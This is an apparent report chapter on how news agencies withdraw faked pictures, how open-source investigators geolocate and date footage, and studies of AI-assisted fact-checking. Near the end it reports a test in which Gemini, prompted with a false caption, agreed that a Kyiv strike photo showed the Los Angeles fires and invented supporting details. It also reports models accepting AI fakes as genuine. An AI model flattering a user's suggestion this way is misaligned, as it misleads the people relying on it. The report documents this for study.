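Agencies have had to withdraw prominent material before, for quite different reasons.

On 5 August 2006, Reuters distributed a photograph by the Lebanese freelancer Adnan Hajj of smoke over Beirut after an Israeli air strike. He had copied parts of the smoke to make it look thicker. Bloggers noticed the repeated pattern, and Reuters withdrew the picture the next day. After finding a second altered photograph, it removed all 920 of his pictures from its archive and stopped working with him.

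In 2008 Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a photograph of a missile test, altered to include a fourth missile in place of one that had failed to launch. Agence France-Presse (AFP) distributed it, and newspapers around the world put it on their front pages. Kaptur recalls that The New York Times exposed the alteration within a day.

On 15 November 2022, after an explosion killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, near the Ukrainian border, AP reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, a NATO member. Its only source was a senior US intelligence official whom it did not name. AP withdrew the report the next day. The missiles were Russian-made, but Ukraine had most likely fired them to defend itself against a Russian attack. The news site Semafor later published internal messages in which an AP editor wrote that they could not imagine a US intelligence official being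 wrong about this. The editor had judged the type of source rather than what this official was in a position to know, much as a picture desk does when it trusts a picture because of who supplied it.

On 10 March 2024 Kensington Palace released a family photograph of the Princess of Wales, who had been out of public view since an operation in January. AP, Reuters, AFP and Getty Images distributed it, then noticed inconsistencies, including a misaligned sleeve on her daughter's cardigan. They issued kill notices the same evening. The next day the princess said that she had edited the picture herself. AFP's global news director, Phil Chetwynd, later said the agency no longer considered the palace a trusted source.

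| | What went wrong | Who noticed | Time until withdrawal or exposure | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, 2006 | A photographer altered his pictures | Bloggers | About a day | Reuters clients |
| AFP, 2008 | A military force supplied an altered picture | The New York Times | Within a day | Front pages worldwide |
| AP, 2022 | One anonymous official was wrong | AP, as other evidence emerged | About a day | News media worldwide |
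| Princess of Wales, 2024 | The palace supplied an edited picture | The agencies | The same day | News media worldwide |
| SalamPix, 2026 | A supplier passed on AI-generated pictures | Belga, then ANP | About two months for the gunman, perhaps years for Mahabad | At least nine German outlets and RTL in the Netherlands |

The earlier errors were found faster, probably because thousands of people were examining the events involved. Governments needed to know who had fired at Poland, and much of the British public was studying the princess's photograph for clues about her health. Few people had reason to study the shoes of an unnamed gunman in Tehran. Most agency pictures also get little scrutiny, so the famous cases make correction look faster than it usually is.

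### How much a correction can undo

A correction is a late form of oversight. Its value depends on how soon it follows the error, how many of the people who saw the error also see the correction, and how many copies of the error it removes.

Suppose the number of people who see a news picture halves every 12 hours. After t hours, the share of its views still to come is

2^(−t/12)

If 80% of clients obey the kill notice at once, it prevents 80% of those remaining views.

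| Kill notice after | Views still to come | Views prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 84% | 67% |
| 1 day | 25% | 20% |
| 3 days | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| 2 months | almost none | almost none |

These numbers are invented, but any story that people read mostly on its first day will give a similar result. Under these assumptions, even the one-day corrections in the earlier cases came after three quarters of the audience had seen the mistake. A late removal still helps, because pictures stay in databases. The picture of the gunman could have illustrated later articles about repression in Iran, and ANP prevented that for its own clients by removing it.

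How quickly a correction must come also depends on what people do with the report. AP corrected its report about Poland within a day. A Russian attack on a NATO member could have led the alliance to consider military action, so a day might have been too long if governments had relied on AP. Governments had their own intelligence, and US and Polish officials were urging caution within hours.

How completely a picture is withdrawn depends partly on who receives the kill notice. An agency sends notices to its own clients, so one from ANP would not by itself have reached a German newspaper that got the same picture from Imago. Abaca Press was the last point from which one message could have reached every agency downstream. A kill notice also cannot reach screenshots and copies on social media.

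Clients then have to act on the notice, and newspapers have a poor record of correcting errors. For *Setting the Record Straight* (2007), Scott Maier of the University of Oregon asked people quoted or described in the stories of ten American daily newspapers whether those stories were accurate. They found factual errors in more than 1,200 stories, and the newspapers had corrected fewer than 2% of those. Clients probably do much better with agency corrections, because a kill notice is harder to ignore than a mistake that nobody has pointed out, and a German publisher that ignored one would lose its legal protection. But Maier's figure is a reason to count how many clients comply instead of assuming that they all do.

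Readers who have already seen the picture are the hardest to reach. DW's notes under its articles help readers who reopen those articles, but few do. RTL's separate explanation had a better chance of reaching people who had seen the originals. The withdrawal of the princess's photograph became a bigger story than the photograph, so the correction probably reached more people than the error, though it also fed rumours about her health.

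People can remember a correction and still be influenced by the error. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert showed this in 1994 with a series of messages about a warehouse fire. Participants read that there were paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and later that the cupboard had been empty. Many who could recall the correction still used the paint to explain the fire. They did so less when the correction came with another possible cause. A newsroom that removes a fake picture may therefore do more good if it also tells readers what is known about the event, instead of only announcing the removal.

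### How common unintended publication is

In the Hannover survey, 23.6% of image buyers said that they or their publication had at some point unintentionally published AI-generated pictures or video, compared with 18.6% a year earlier. Bauernschmitt calls this a clear increase, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests.

The percentages represent about 53 of the 225 picture buyers who answered the question in 2026 and 42 of the 226 who answered in 2025. With groups of that size, chance alone would produce a gap of five points or more in roughly one comparison out of five. The question was also whether they had *ever* published a fake, so the figure would rise over time even if the number of incidents each year stayed the same, because people who published one in an earlier year still count.

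About half of the image buyers worked in journalism, and the rest in advertising, public relations or other media. Several may have answered for the same publication, so 23.6% is not strictly a share of media outlets. The figure may also be too low, because people can only report fakes they have found out about. The survey closed on 28 February 2026, just before the SalamPix affair became public, and DW, Der Spiegel and RTL would have had more to report in March.

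Kaptur uses the figure to argue that publishers are letting fakes through and that agencies have the fewest fakes of anyone in the supply chain. The survey doesn't establish that, because its questions didn't cover where the fakes had come from, and some may have come from agencies. Kaptur also notes that AI-generated pictures made up only 0.015% of the holdings that agencies disclosed. But that figure includes only pictures that twelve agencies knew to be AI-generated. A SalamPix picture in one of their databases would have been counted as a photograph. dpa's picture business, which has an interest in how agencies look, funded the survey, though nothing in the figures suggests that they were slanted.

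### Whether the chain worked

Paul Melcher, who wrote the Kaptur article and has held senior posts at several picture agencies, thinks the affair ended about as well as could be expected. The same network that spread the fakes exposed and withdrew them. He concedes that correcting errors is a weaker guarantee than preventing them, but suspects it is the most realistic one available. He also observes that the network has almost always caught its own errors.

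Belga and ANP found the fakes without outside help, and one sceptical agency was enough to stop all the others, as the theory of cascades would predict. These cases can't show that the chain catches nearly all errors, because we know only about the errors that somebody caught. Some of the famous ones also came to light outside the agencies, when bloggers caught Hajj and a client caught the fourth missile.

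Melcher also argues that responsibility should stay spread along the chain so that everyone in it has a reason to check. He is responding to reports that some German magazines have asked agencies to sign letters accepting full liability for fakes. A magazine with such a letter would have less reason to check its pictures. But shared responsibility did not lead anyone to check SalamPix's pictures, and it did not help Skitka's pairs of students.

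The agencies' German association, the BVPA, has since set out its view of who should do what in *Vertrauen in visuelle Informationen sichern*, published in June 2026 after a meeting with others in the industry. The BVPA says its members check a picture's origin, metadata and plausibility, but that nobody can guarantee that every picture is authentic. It says detection tools can supplement but not replace human expertise, and that members will use them where the cost is reasonable. In its view, verification and the final decision to publish remain a central task of the client's picture desk.

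BVPA leaves verification to the picture desks, while the law, through agency privilege, allows the desks to rely on the agencies. Each position is reasonable, but they are hard to reconcile in daily practice because a picture can pass through both an agency and a picture desk without anybody having verified it.

An editor can avoid this problem without rechecking everything. In the earlier example, a ten-minute delay counted as a loss of 10 units and publishing a fake as a loss of 200. If a one-minute look at full size counts as a loss of 1 unit and catches 40% of fakes, it is worth doing whenever the chance of a fake is above 1.25%. For a picture by one of dpa's own photographers, the chance is surely far lower, and the desk can publish it without the extra look. For a dramatic street scene from a country that few reporters can enter, sent by a small, unfamiliar agency, the chance may well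 be higher. The editor can tell which kind of picture it is by reading the credit line, which takes a few seconds.

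## Open-source investigators: methods and failures under pressure

When an editor doesn't know the supplier named in a credit line, somebody has to check the scene itself. Open-source investigators can do this without a detector, and anyone with the same material can repeat their work, but the work is slow. People who rushed it have accused an innocent student of terrorism, and major newsrooms have drawn conflicting conclusions from the same video.

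### Finding the place and the date

Geolocation means working out where somebody filmed something. The investigator lists fixed features in the frame, such as a minaret, a bend in the road or a line of hills, then looks for the same arrangement on satellite images. If five unrelated features each fitted one place in 20, all five together would fit only one place in 3.2 million. In reality, neighbouring towns look alike, so one unusual feature, such as the outline of a ridge, may narrow the search more than several ordinary ones.

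To date a clip, the investigator narrows down a period. The first upload sets the latest possible moment. Satellite images may show that a wall in the clip did not exist before a certain month, and weather records can rule out rainy days. Shadows can narrow the period further, because their length depends on how high the sun is:

height of the noon sun = 90° − |latitude − δ|

shadow length = height of the object / tan(height of the sun)

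Here δ is the latitude where the sun is directly overhead at noon. It moves from 23.4° south (δ = −23.4°) in December to 23.4° north in June. For Tehran, at 35.7° north, the formulas give these results.

| Date | Height of the noon sun | Shadow of a person 1.8 m tall |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December | 30.9° | 3.0 m |
| 20 March and 22 September | 54.3° | 1.3 m |
| 21 June | 77.7° | 0.4 m |

An object casts the same noon shadow in March and September, so an investigator using shadows to date a clip needs another clue, such as leaves on the trees. If the sun's measured height could be off by three degrees, the investigator can date a late March clip to within about a week either way, but a June clip only to within a month, because the noon sun's height hardly changes around midsummer. At other times of day, the investigator also needs the shadow's direction.

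Investigators can use a second recording to locate things they couldn't locate from one. One camera shows only the direction of a light in the sky. A light 10 degrees above the horizon could be 1 km away and 176 metres up, or 20 km away and 3.5 km up. A camera somewhere else gives a second line of sight, and the light is where the two lines cross.

For this kind of measurement, the investigator needs the earliest copy of each file. Platforms may change a video's frame rate, and Malachy Browne of the New York Times told CJR that a copy can miss a detonation as a result. A flash that lasts a thirtieth of a second can fall between two frames of a copy that has only 15 per second.

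### A killing in Cameroon

In July 2018 a video spread online showing soldiers leading two women and two children along a path and shooting them. Cameroon's government dismissed it as fake. *Anatomy of a Killing* (2018), a film by the BBC's investigative unit for Africa, explains how the unit found where and when the killings took place.

| Clue | What it established |
|---|---|
| The outline of a ridge behind the path | The soldiers were near Zelevet, in the far north of Cameroon |
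| Buildings in the clip, compared with satellite images | Somebody filmed it between November 2014 and February 2016 |
| A footpath that appears only in the hot, dry season | The month was between January and April, so the year was 2015 |
| The soldiers' shadows | The date was between 20 March and 5 April 2015 |

The team spent hours trying and failing to match the ridge before a Cameroonian source suggested looking around Zelevet. Any viewer could then check the match, but the source's local knowledge had made the search manageable. The film came out in late September, about ten weeks after the video surfaced, though the team had also identified soldiers in that time. In 2020 a military court sentenced four soldiers to ten years in prison.

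Investigators can find a location much faster when reports already name the town. After the strike on the school in Minab, broadcasters in the Eurovision network worked together to locate it. Eurovision News Spotlight describes how they used satellite images to place the school near two Revolutionary Guard buildings, which they identified from signs in Farsi, and then used eyewitness videos to help confirm the area.

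Geolocation works worst for some of the witnesses in the most danger, because their genuine pictures may show nothing that investigators can match to a place. During the crackdown on protesters in January 2026, people in Shiraz photographed pools of blood on a pavement. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, explain that every frame shows only the ground because anyone who raised a phone higher risked being seen.

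### Real places in doubtful videos

Finding where a clip was filmed used to be good evidence that it was genuine, because few forgers could reproduce a real street. The Evin prison video showed that this inference is no longer safe. Staff of WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video, discuss a harder case in the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt*.

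In June 2025, Iranian state media circulated what looked like security-camera footage of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tehran. Some investigators matched the buildings, compared the clip with other verified footage and declared it genuine. AI-detection specialists found blurred areas and thought the explosion's effect on motorcycles and pedestrians looked unnatural. Nobody disputes that the strike happened, but the experts have not settled whether the video is authentic.

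Matching the buildings could not show whether anyone had altered the file. The original recording would be better evidence, but the public version was a film of a monitor playing the footage. Footage from a second camera on the same street would also help, because a forger would have to make both views agree down to the position of each motorcycle.

### Habits that slow people down

Publishing the reasoning along with the conclusion is some of the best protection against haste. GeoConfirmed, a volunteer project that maps war footage, publishes coordinates beside links to the footage, so that readers can look for the same roofs in a satellite image. Schellmann and colleagues want newsrooms with specialist teams to publish their checks step by step, so that smaller newsrooms can learn from them.

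An investigator who shows the evidence can also publish sooner. After federal agents shot Alex Pretti and Renee Good in Minneapolis, Bellingcat, a group that helped pioneer open-source investigation, posted its findings as it made them. Its founder, Eliot Higgins, told CJR that the group expected false statements from the government and didn't want to wait 24 hours for a finished article. In one post, Bellingcat synchronised videos of agents disarming and shooting Pretti so that viewers could compare the angles themselves.

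Investigators who wait can publish too late to influence opinion. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of freshly dug graves for the children of Minab, some opposition accounts called it AI-generated. Investigators confirmed it was authentic, but Alimardani and Rigot argue that such confirmation often comes after people have made up their minds. Still, an early finding that is wrong can start a cascade if others copy only the conclusion.

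A second investigator can catch mistakes, preferably by working without seeing the first one's answer. Suppose an analyst gets ten locations out of 100 wrong. If a colleague sees each answer and approves six of the ten wrong ones, six errors remain. If the colleague starts from the clip alone and also gets one in ten wrong, both will be wrong on one clip in 100. Even on that clip, they will usually have picked different wrong places, so the disagreement will reveal the problem. Two people separately naming the same street corner is therefore better evidence than two people separately answering "fake". However, a misleading clue, such as a shop sign with another town's name, can lead both to the same wrong place.

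Research on forensic examiners supports withholding information from the second person. In *A hierarchy of expert performance applied to digital forensics* (2021), Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror gave 53 examiners the same hard drive to analyse but different information about the case. Those who had read that the suspect might be innocent recorded the fewest traces of evidence. Examiners given the same information also differed considerably from each other, so withholding it would not have made them agree. But disagreement is useful to an editor who would otherwise hear only one opinion.

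Investigators can also say how sure they are. Sam Gregory, who runs WITNESS, gives an example in its *IFRC World Disasters Report 2026* (2026) in which a technical analysis reaches 85% confidence and human reporting fills the gap. Reporting can raise that confidence without bringing it to 100%. If the analysis puts the odds that a clip is genuine at 85 to 15, and a witness's account is ten times likelier if the clip is genuine than if it isn't, the odds rise to 850 to 15, or about 98%. An account from someone who has only watched the clip online doesn't change the odds. The calculation also requires the starting figure to be a real probability, which a detector's score often isn't.

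Sometimes a checker can honestly say only that a claim is "not yet verified". Alexios Mantzarlis, who founded the investigations outlet Indicator, recommends in the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* that journalists who can't reach a place share what is known and unknown before they have finished verifying. An editor has to accept that answer without treating it as a failure, or the checker will soon stop giving it.

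### WITNESS's expert group

A local newsroom with a suspicious file may have nobody to ask for a second opinion. WITNESS set up its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force for such cases in March 2023 (anlen and Wojciak, 2025, *TRIED*). Journalists, fact-checkers and human rights workers send it disputed files, which forensic specialists analyse. GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes* reported in 2024 that the group had about 40 experts in 15 teams and limited capacity. The group gave priority to people with little access to detection tools over large newspapers with their own investigators.

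Even specialists often can't give a clear answer. WITNESS reports that advanced detection tools gave no reliable result in 36% of the cases the group analysed, for reasons such as heavy compression or unrepresentative training data. These were difficult cases that somebody thought worth sending to experts, so the failure rate on ordinary files may be lower. Some experts decline files of very poor quality, which is better than guessing but leaves the newsroom without an answer.

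Gregory described three audio cases at a 2025 conference, according to Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* (2025). The first was a real recording of a politician calling a voter gullible and encouraging lying to them. In the second, a politician dismissed real recordings as AI-generated. The third was a walkie-talkie conversation in which a military leader appeared to call for the bombing of civilians. The experts could not establish whether it was real, and left the question open despite the seriousness of the accusation.

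People sometimes have to correct AI-detection tools. In a Georgian court case against protesters, detection software flagged a video as AI. Wojciak and anlen (2025) explain in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* that experts traced the result to blurred sections and a red circle somebody had added to mark a detail. In another case, a linguist and native Spanish speaker helped confirm that a recording of Bolivia's former president Evo Morales was authentic. But for several recordings, the experts didn't know the language, so they had to rely on the tools and couldn't spot the tools' errors.

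Gregory says about a third of the cases now involve people denying that a real event happened. These cases are harder to settle than fakes, and the genuine photograph of Senator McConnell is an example. Wojciak and anlen do not report how long the analyses took, so an editor can't assume that an answer will come before a deadline. The group is probably more useful for deciding whether to keep using a clip than whether to run it in the first ten minutes.

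### The search for the Boston bombers

On 18 April 2013, three days after two bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon, the FBI released blurry pictures of two suspects. Reddit users had already set up a forum to find the bombers in photographs of the crowd. Some thought one suspect looked like Sunil Tripathi, a student at Brown University who had been missing for a month.

The resemblance was very weak evidence. If one young man in 10,000 looked as much like the blurry picture as Tripathi did, there would be about 100 such men in every million, and at most one of them would be the suspect. People who search through thousands of faces for a match will nearly always find one. Tripathi's disappearance made him seem a better match than the others, although it had no known connection with the bombing.

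That night the real suspects killed an officer and fought a gun battle with police, and thousands of people listened to police radio online. Alexis Madrigal reconstructed what followed in The Atlantic. At 2:14 a.m. an officer read out a surname, Mulugeta, and spelled it, adding "M as in Mike". At 2:43 a.m. a Twitter user posted that police had identified two suspects, "Mike Mulugeta" and Sunil Tripathi. The name "Mike" came from the officer's spelling. Madrigal listened to the recording repeatedly and found no mention of Tripathi before the tweet.

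Journalists repeated the claim, and at about 3 a.m. an account with a very large following spread it. By about 7 a.m. news organisations had named the actual suspects, the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, but Tripathi's family had already received a flood of accusations. Reddit publicly apologised on 22 April. The next day, police recovered Tripathi's body from the water in Providence.

The claim was that the police had said a name on a recorded radio channel. Anybody could have checked this again by replaying the recording, but people treated the number of others repeating the claim as confirmation. "Not yet verified" would also have been an easy answer, because the public did not need a name from Reddit. The police already had the photographs and could follow up a tip in private. Tripathi's innocence is not in dispute, but it is still unclear how his name got into the tweet.

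### The explosion at Al-Ahli hospital

On the evening of 17 October 2023, an explosion hit the grounds of the Al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City, where many displaced people were sheltering. Gaza's health ministry, part of the Hamas-run government, blamed an Israeli air strike and later put the death toll at 471. Israel said the armed group Palestinian Islamic Jihad had fired a rocket that failed in flight and caused the explosion.

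CJR recalls that several breaking-news teams, including those at the New York Times and CNN, first reported the ministry's accusation. The Times later acknowledged in an editors' note that its early coverage had relied too heavily on Hamas's claims without making clear that nobody could immediately verify them. A BBC correspondent said on air that it was hard to see what the explosion could be other than an Israeli strike, and the BBC later accepted that this speculation was wrong.

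The BBC's own verification team, BBC Verify, was more careful the next day. It contacted 20 think tanks, universities and companies with expertise in weapons. Six gave an opinion, and the team reported that the evidence was inconclusive. By then it also had daylight pictures, which nobody could have had on the first night. They showed burned cars and a small crater, which some of the experts thought didn't fit a large Israeli bomb.

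Over the following days, the argument turned to a live Al Jazeera broadcast in which a light rises into the sky, changes direction and flashes shortly before the hospital explodes. The Associated Press and the Wall Street Journal concluded that the light was a rocket from Gaza that had broken up. The New York Times compared the broadcast with footage from cameras in Israel and traced the light back to a launch on the Israeli side. It reported that the object had exploded at least two miles from the hospital and was probably unrelated to the explosion there. AP amended its analysis after more videos appeared but kept its overall assessment.

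The Times had not shown that Israel hit the hospital, and a failed Palestinian rocket remained possible. Human Rights Watch concluded in November 2023 that the explosion probably came from a rocket-propelled munition of a kind Palestinian armed groups commonly use, and called for a full investigation. The research group Forensic Architecture disputed Israel's account. Israel released a recording of what it said were Hamas members discussing a failed rocket. According to GIJN, Arab journalists doubted the accents and dialect, and Britain's Channel 4 News thought it had probably been stitched together from two recordings. US intelligence agencies put the deaths at 100 to 300, far below the ministry's figure.

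On the first night, newsrooms were unwilling to leave the cause open. They could have reported an explosion with many feared dead, and said in the headline that nobody had established who was responsible. Attributing the accusation to "Palestinians" was accurate, but it gave readers one explanation before anyone had tested it.

The later analyses had a different weakness. Several newsrooms worked independently but relied on the same view of the light, and one camera can't show how far away an object is. The close timing also made it easy to assume that the light and the explosion were connected. A second analyst who was asked only where the object came from, and not told about the hospital, might have questioned the connection sooner. Browne told CJR that the work required the original footage and repeated editorial checks. He was defending his own team's analysis, but the geometry supports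 his point.

### Bias before the analysis begins

McDermott, Koenig and Murray (2021), in *Open Source Information's Blind Spot*, examine bias at two stages of open-source investigations of international crimes. Investigators first look for relevant material, which some crimes, regions and groups are less likely than others to leave online. They then interpret what they found, and both their expectations and the software they use can influence what seems important.

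A blind second analyst helps only with the second stage. If nobody filmed an attack in a village without an internet connection, two independent analysts will miss it. Search engines and recommendation systems can widen the gap by showing an investigator more of what other people have already watched. The article is an argument about how bias can arise and doesn't measure how many investigations go wrong.

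The problem may be growing. Alison Killing of the Financial Times told CJR that investigators have had far less footage from Gaza and Iran than they once had from Syria and Ukraine. With fewer videos, they rely more on each clip and have less to compare it with. They can partly make up for this by interviewing witnesses. People from the area may also notice a wrong accent or an implausible street scene that a distant analyst would miss.

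### Satellite images in 2026

Investigators have used satellite images as the reference for checking all other evidence. During the 2026 war with Iran, the images became less reliable and less available.

The Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, posted "before" and "after" images supposedly showing a destroyed American radar in Qatar. According to an AFP report in the Taipei Times, somebody had used AI to alter a 2025 Google Earth image of a US base in Bahrain. The cars were in the same positions in the original and in the supposed aftermath, but the fake still got millions of views. Another fake satellite image had meaningless coordinates printed on it and contained a SynthID watermark. Impostor accounts that copy the style of open-source investigators help spread such pictures.

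An old image was enough to expose the Bahrain fake because its maker had started from one. But investigators needed a new image to tell whether the real radar in Qatar was damaged, and new images became harder to get. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reports that the satellite company Planet Labs extended its delay on detailed images of the region from four days to two weeks. Its competitor Vantor stopped releasing pictures of bases belonging to the United States and its allies. When the Washington Post asked, each company denied that a government had ordered the restrictions. In April, according to CJR, Planet stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East.

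A fake picture of a burning base could therefore circulate for two weeks before an outside investigator got a detailed image to compare it with. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free pictures, but each pixel covers a ten-metre square of ground. That resolution can show a burned-out warehouse, but not whether a radar dish is intact.

The archive isn't entirely reliable either. In July 2026 Google added an image generator to Google Earth that let people create false satellite views, then quickly reversed the change after journalists and others objected. Schellmann and colleagues warn that the website, public record or voice on the phone that a reporter checks against may itself be fabricated. An investigator who matches a clip to a reference picture now also has to establish where that picture came from, so each check takes longer. Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch told the Reuters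 Institute that the large number of fakes slows his team down but hasn't fundamentally changed how it investigates.

### Asking AI where a picture was taken

AI can shorten the search for a location. *PIGEON* (2023), by Haas, Skreta and colleagues at Stanford, describes a model whose guesses were within 25 km of the right spot for over 40% of street-level images. A circle of that radius covers about 2,000 square kilometres, more than Greater London. An investigator could use such a guess to choose which region's satellite images to open, much as the BBC did with information from its Cameroonian source, but couldn't use it to verify a street.

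In June 2025 Bellingcat gave 20 AI models the same 25 unpublished travel photographs. Only three models, all from OpenAI, did better than Google's image search, and not by much. Models have improved greatly since, so both results probably understate what current ones can do. Neither test measured how often a model gives a location for a scene that doesn't exist.

WITNESS staff describe a few such tests in a Reuters Institute article. They generated fake CCTV footage from the Gaza border, and ChatGPT suggested two real crossings where it might have been filmed. ChatGPT and Gemini both accepted an AI-generated picture of Times Square as genuine and described its landmarks. In another test, the staff used AI to make a burned-out shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, look intact in an image, and added a false time from after the fire. Gemini found that the shadows fitted that time, and mentioned the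 fire only when asked directly whether the building still looked like that. These are selected failures, so they don't give an error rate, and the models have changed since.

The most useful test for checkers varied the wording of the question. Gemini correctly identified a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv when asked about it neutrally. When the user said they had read that it showed the Los Angeles fires and asked for confirmation, Gemini agreed and supplied supporting details. Because the user had already suggested an answer, Gemini's agreement was not an independent opinion. To get one, a checker should give the model the picture without its caption, ask for several possible places and the visible features that support each, and then compare those features with the map.

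## Which kinds of AI help make human fact-checkers more accurate

A checker who asks a model which visible features support each possible location can compare those features with a map, rather than just accept or reject the model's answer to whether the picture shows Kyiv. Researchers at Google DeepMind have measured how much this difference matters when people check written claims. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI fact-checker assess 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot Gemini had written in reply to real users. Three specially trained raters had already judged each sentence, and the researchers treated their majority view as the correct answer.

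The AI fact-checker splits a sentence into its factual claims, searches the web for each one, picks out quotations, reasons about what they imply and gives a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded the runs with formatting errors. They used the most common verdict among the remaining runs as the AI's answer, and the percentage of those runs that produced it as the AI's confidence. If 40 runs remained and 30 of them produced the verdict "accurate", the AI's answer was "accurate" with 75% confidence.

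The human raters were 475 people recruited online for general competence rather than fact-checking experience. They could search the web but had no help from the AI. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the AI was right 87.7% of the time. Five or six raters judged each sentence, and the majority was right 80.6% of the time. If the raters had made their mistakes independently, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time, so many of them must have been wrong about the same sentences.

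### Sending uncertain cases to people

The AI did much worse on sentences where its runs gave different verdicts. Jain and colleagues therefore accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the human majority verdict otherwise.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | Human majority right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 62% | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% | AI |
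| 62% or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% | People |
| **All** | **1,918** | **87.7%** | **80.6%** | **The rule: 89.3%** |

The rule gets about 30 more sentences right than the AI does alone. The gain is small, but it requires people to check only 15% of the sentences.

However, nobody checks the other 85%, so better human checking can't reduce the mistakes there. The AI was confident and wrong about roughly 125 sentences, more than half of the 205 or so mistakes that remain under the rule.

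This weakness would matter more with news pictures. The chatbot's false sentences were ordinary errors, not designed to get past a fact-checker, but people who make fake pictures can test drafts against a detector. Under this rule, a fake that passed easily would be published without human review. A newsroom could send high-impact items to a person regardless of the detector's confidence.

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it worked about as well as any on these sentences. They had no separate set to test it on, so the result may slightly overstate the gain. But a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on that exact choice. It does require the AI to be less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. This was true of the system they tested, but a newsroom would have to check that it is true for its own detector and material.

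### Verdicts and evidence

On the 280 uncertain sentences, the AI was less accurate than the people it was supposed to help. Jain and colleagues tested whether it could still help them by comparing ten separate groups of about 72 people. One group had no help. Eight groups saw different selections from the AI's output, which consisted of search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and a confidence score. The last group saw two outputs that argued for opposite answers. The researchers warned everyone who had help that it could be misleading.

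People without help were right 67.3% of the time. Only the search results with quoted evidence clearly improved on this, raising accuracy to 73.3% (p = 0.023). Search results alone made almost no difference, at 68.7%, and people who saw the two opposing arguments scored 64.9%. Dividing the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right helps explain these results.

| What people saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
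|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 71.3% in this table is the accuracy of individuals on the sentences that the AI got right. It matches the majority's accuracy in the earlier table only by coincidence. The 45% is an estimate that follows from the other figures in its row.)

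Adding reasoning and verdicts made people much more accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects nearly cancelled out. Quoted evidence helped less when the AI was right but did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong. The rise from 61.5% to 64.0% could easily be due to chance.

An AI can find the right page and draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose it checks a sentence that gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, and it quotes a page that gives 1932 as the start of construction and 1936 as the opening. If the AI then calls the sentence accurate, a person who sees only the quotation can still get the answer right. But Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by the AI's final verdict, not by the quality of its evidence, so their result doesn't show that people can cope with misleading quotations.

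Showing people the AI's confidence score didn't keep wrong verdicts from misleading them either. The AI had low confidence in all 280 sentences, yet when its verdict was wrong, people who saw the verdict and the score still did significantly worse than people without help. Even when Jain and colleagues offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for scoring at least 80%, people still followed wrong verdicts that came with reasoning.

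The advantage of evidence over verdicts is less certain across all 280 sentences. People were significantly more accurate with evidence than with opposing arguments or a verdict with a confidence score, but the difference between evidence (73.3%) and verdicts with reasoning (69.8%) could be due to chance. The case for evidence rests mainly on the results for sentences the AI got wrong.

To see how evidence would affect the routing rule, Jain and colleagues ran that condition again with 264 people and combined several ratings of each sentence. The majority rating was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, which raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%. But people from the earlier experiments could take part again, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

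None of these people had a news deadline. They worked in one-hour sessions, and the researchers encouraged them to spend more time on fewer sentences. They completed about 14 sentences an hour. They were also checking text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same holds for a detector that marks suspicious areas of a picture.

### How accurate an AI must be before its verdict helps

The figures in the last table allow a rough estimate of when a newsroom should show people an AI's verdict. If the AI is right with probability p, then

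accuracy with the verdict = 0.86p + 0.45(1 − p)

accuracy with evidence only = 0.793p + 0.64(1 − p)

| AI is right on | AI alone | Person with evidence, reasoning and verdicts | Person with evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of items | 50% | 66% | 72% |
| 60% of items | 60% | 70% | 73% |
| 75% of items | 75% | 76% | 75% |
| 90% of items | 90% | 82% | 78% |

Below about 74%, people do best with evidence alone, and above about 76%, the AI does better without them. Showing a person the AI's verdict and letting them decide, which is how most detectors are used, improves accuracy only between those two figures.

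The exact range isn't reliable, because people would probably do better in every condition on easier sentences. A newsroom may also want a person to decide for reasons other than accuracy, such as responsibility for what it publishes. But if the person is there to catch the AI's mistakes, showing them the AI's conclusion works against that purpose.

### Fast explanations and slow reading

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) measured how much time evidence takes to read. The study gave 80 people a set of claims, half of them true, that other people had written to be hard to check. One group saw only the claims. The other four also saw passages from Wikipedia, ChatGPT's explanation of why a claim was true or false, both of these, or ChatGPT's arguments for each side.

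| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% | |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | |

Overall accuracy was 74% with ChatGPT's explanations and 73% with passages. In ten minutes, a checker could get through ten claims with explanations but only four with passages, so a newsroom that measured only accuracy and speed would choose explanations. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations were less accurate than people who saw only the claim. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they rarely noticed the errors.

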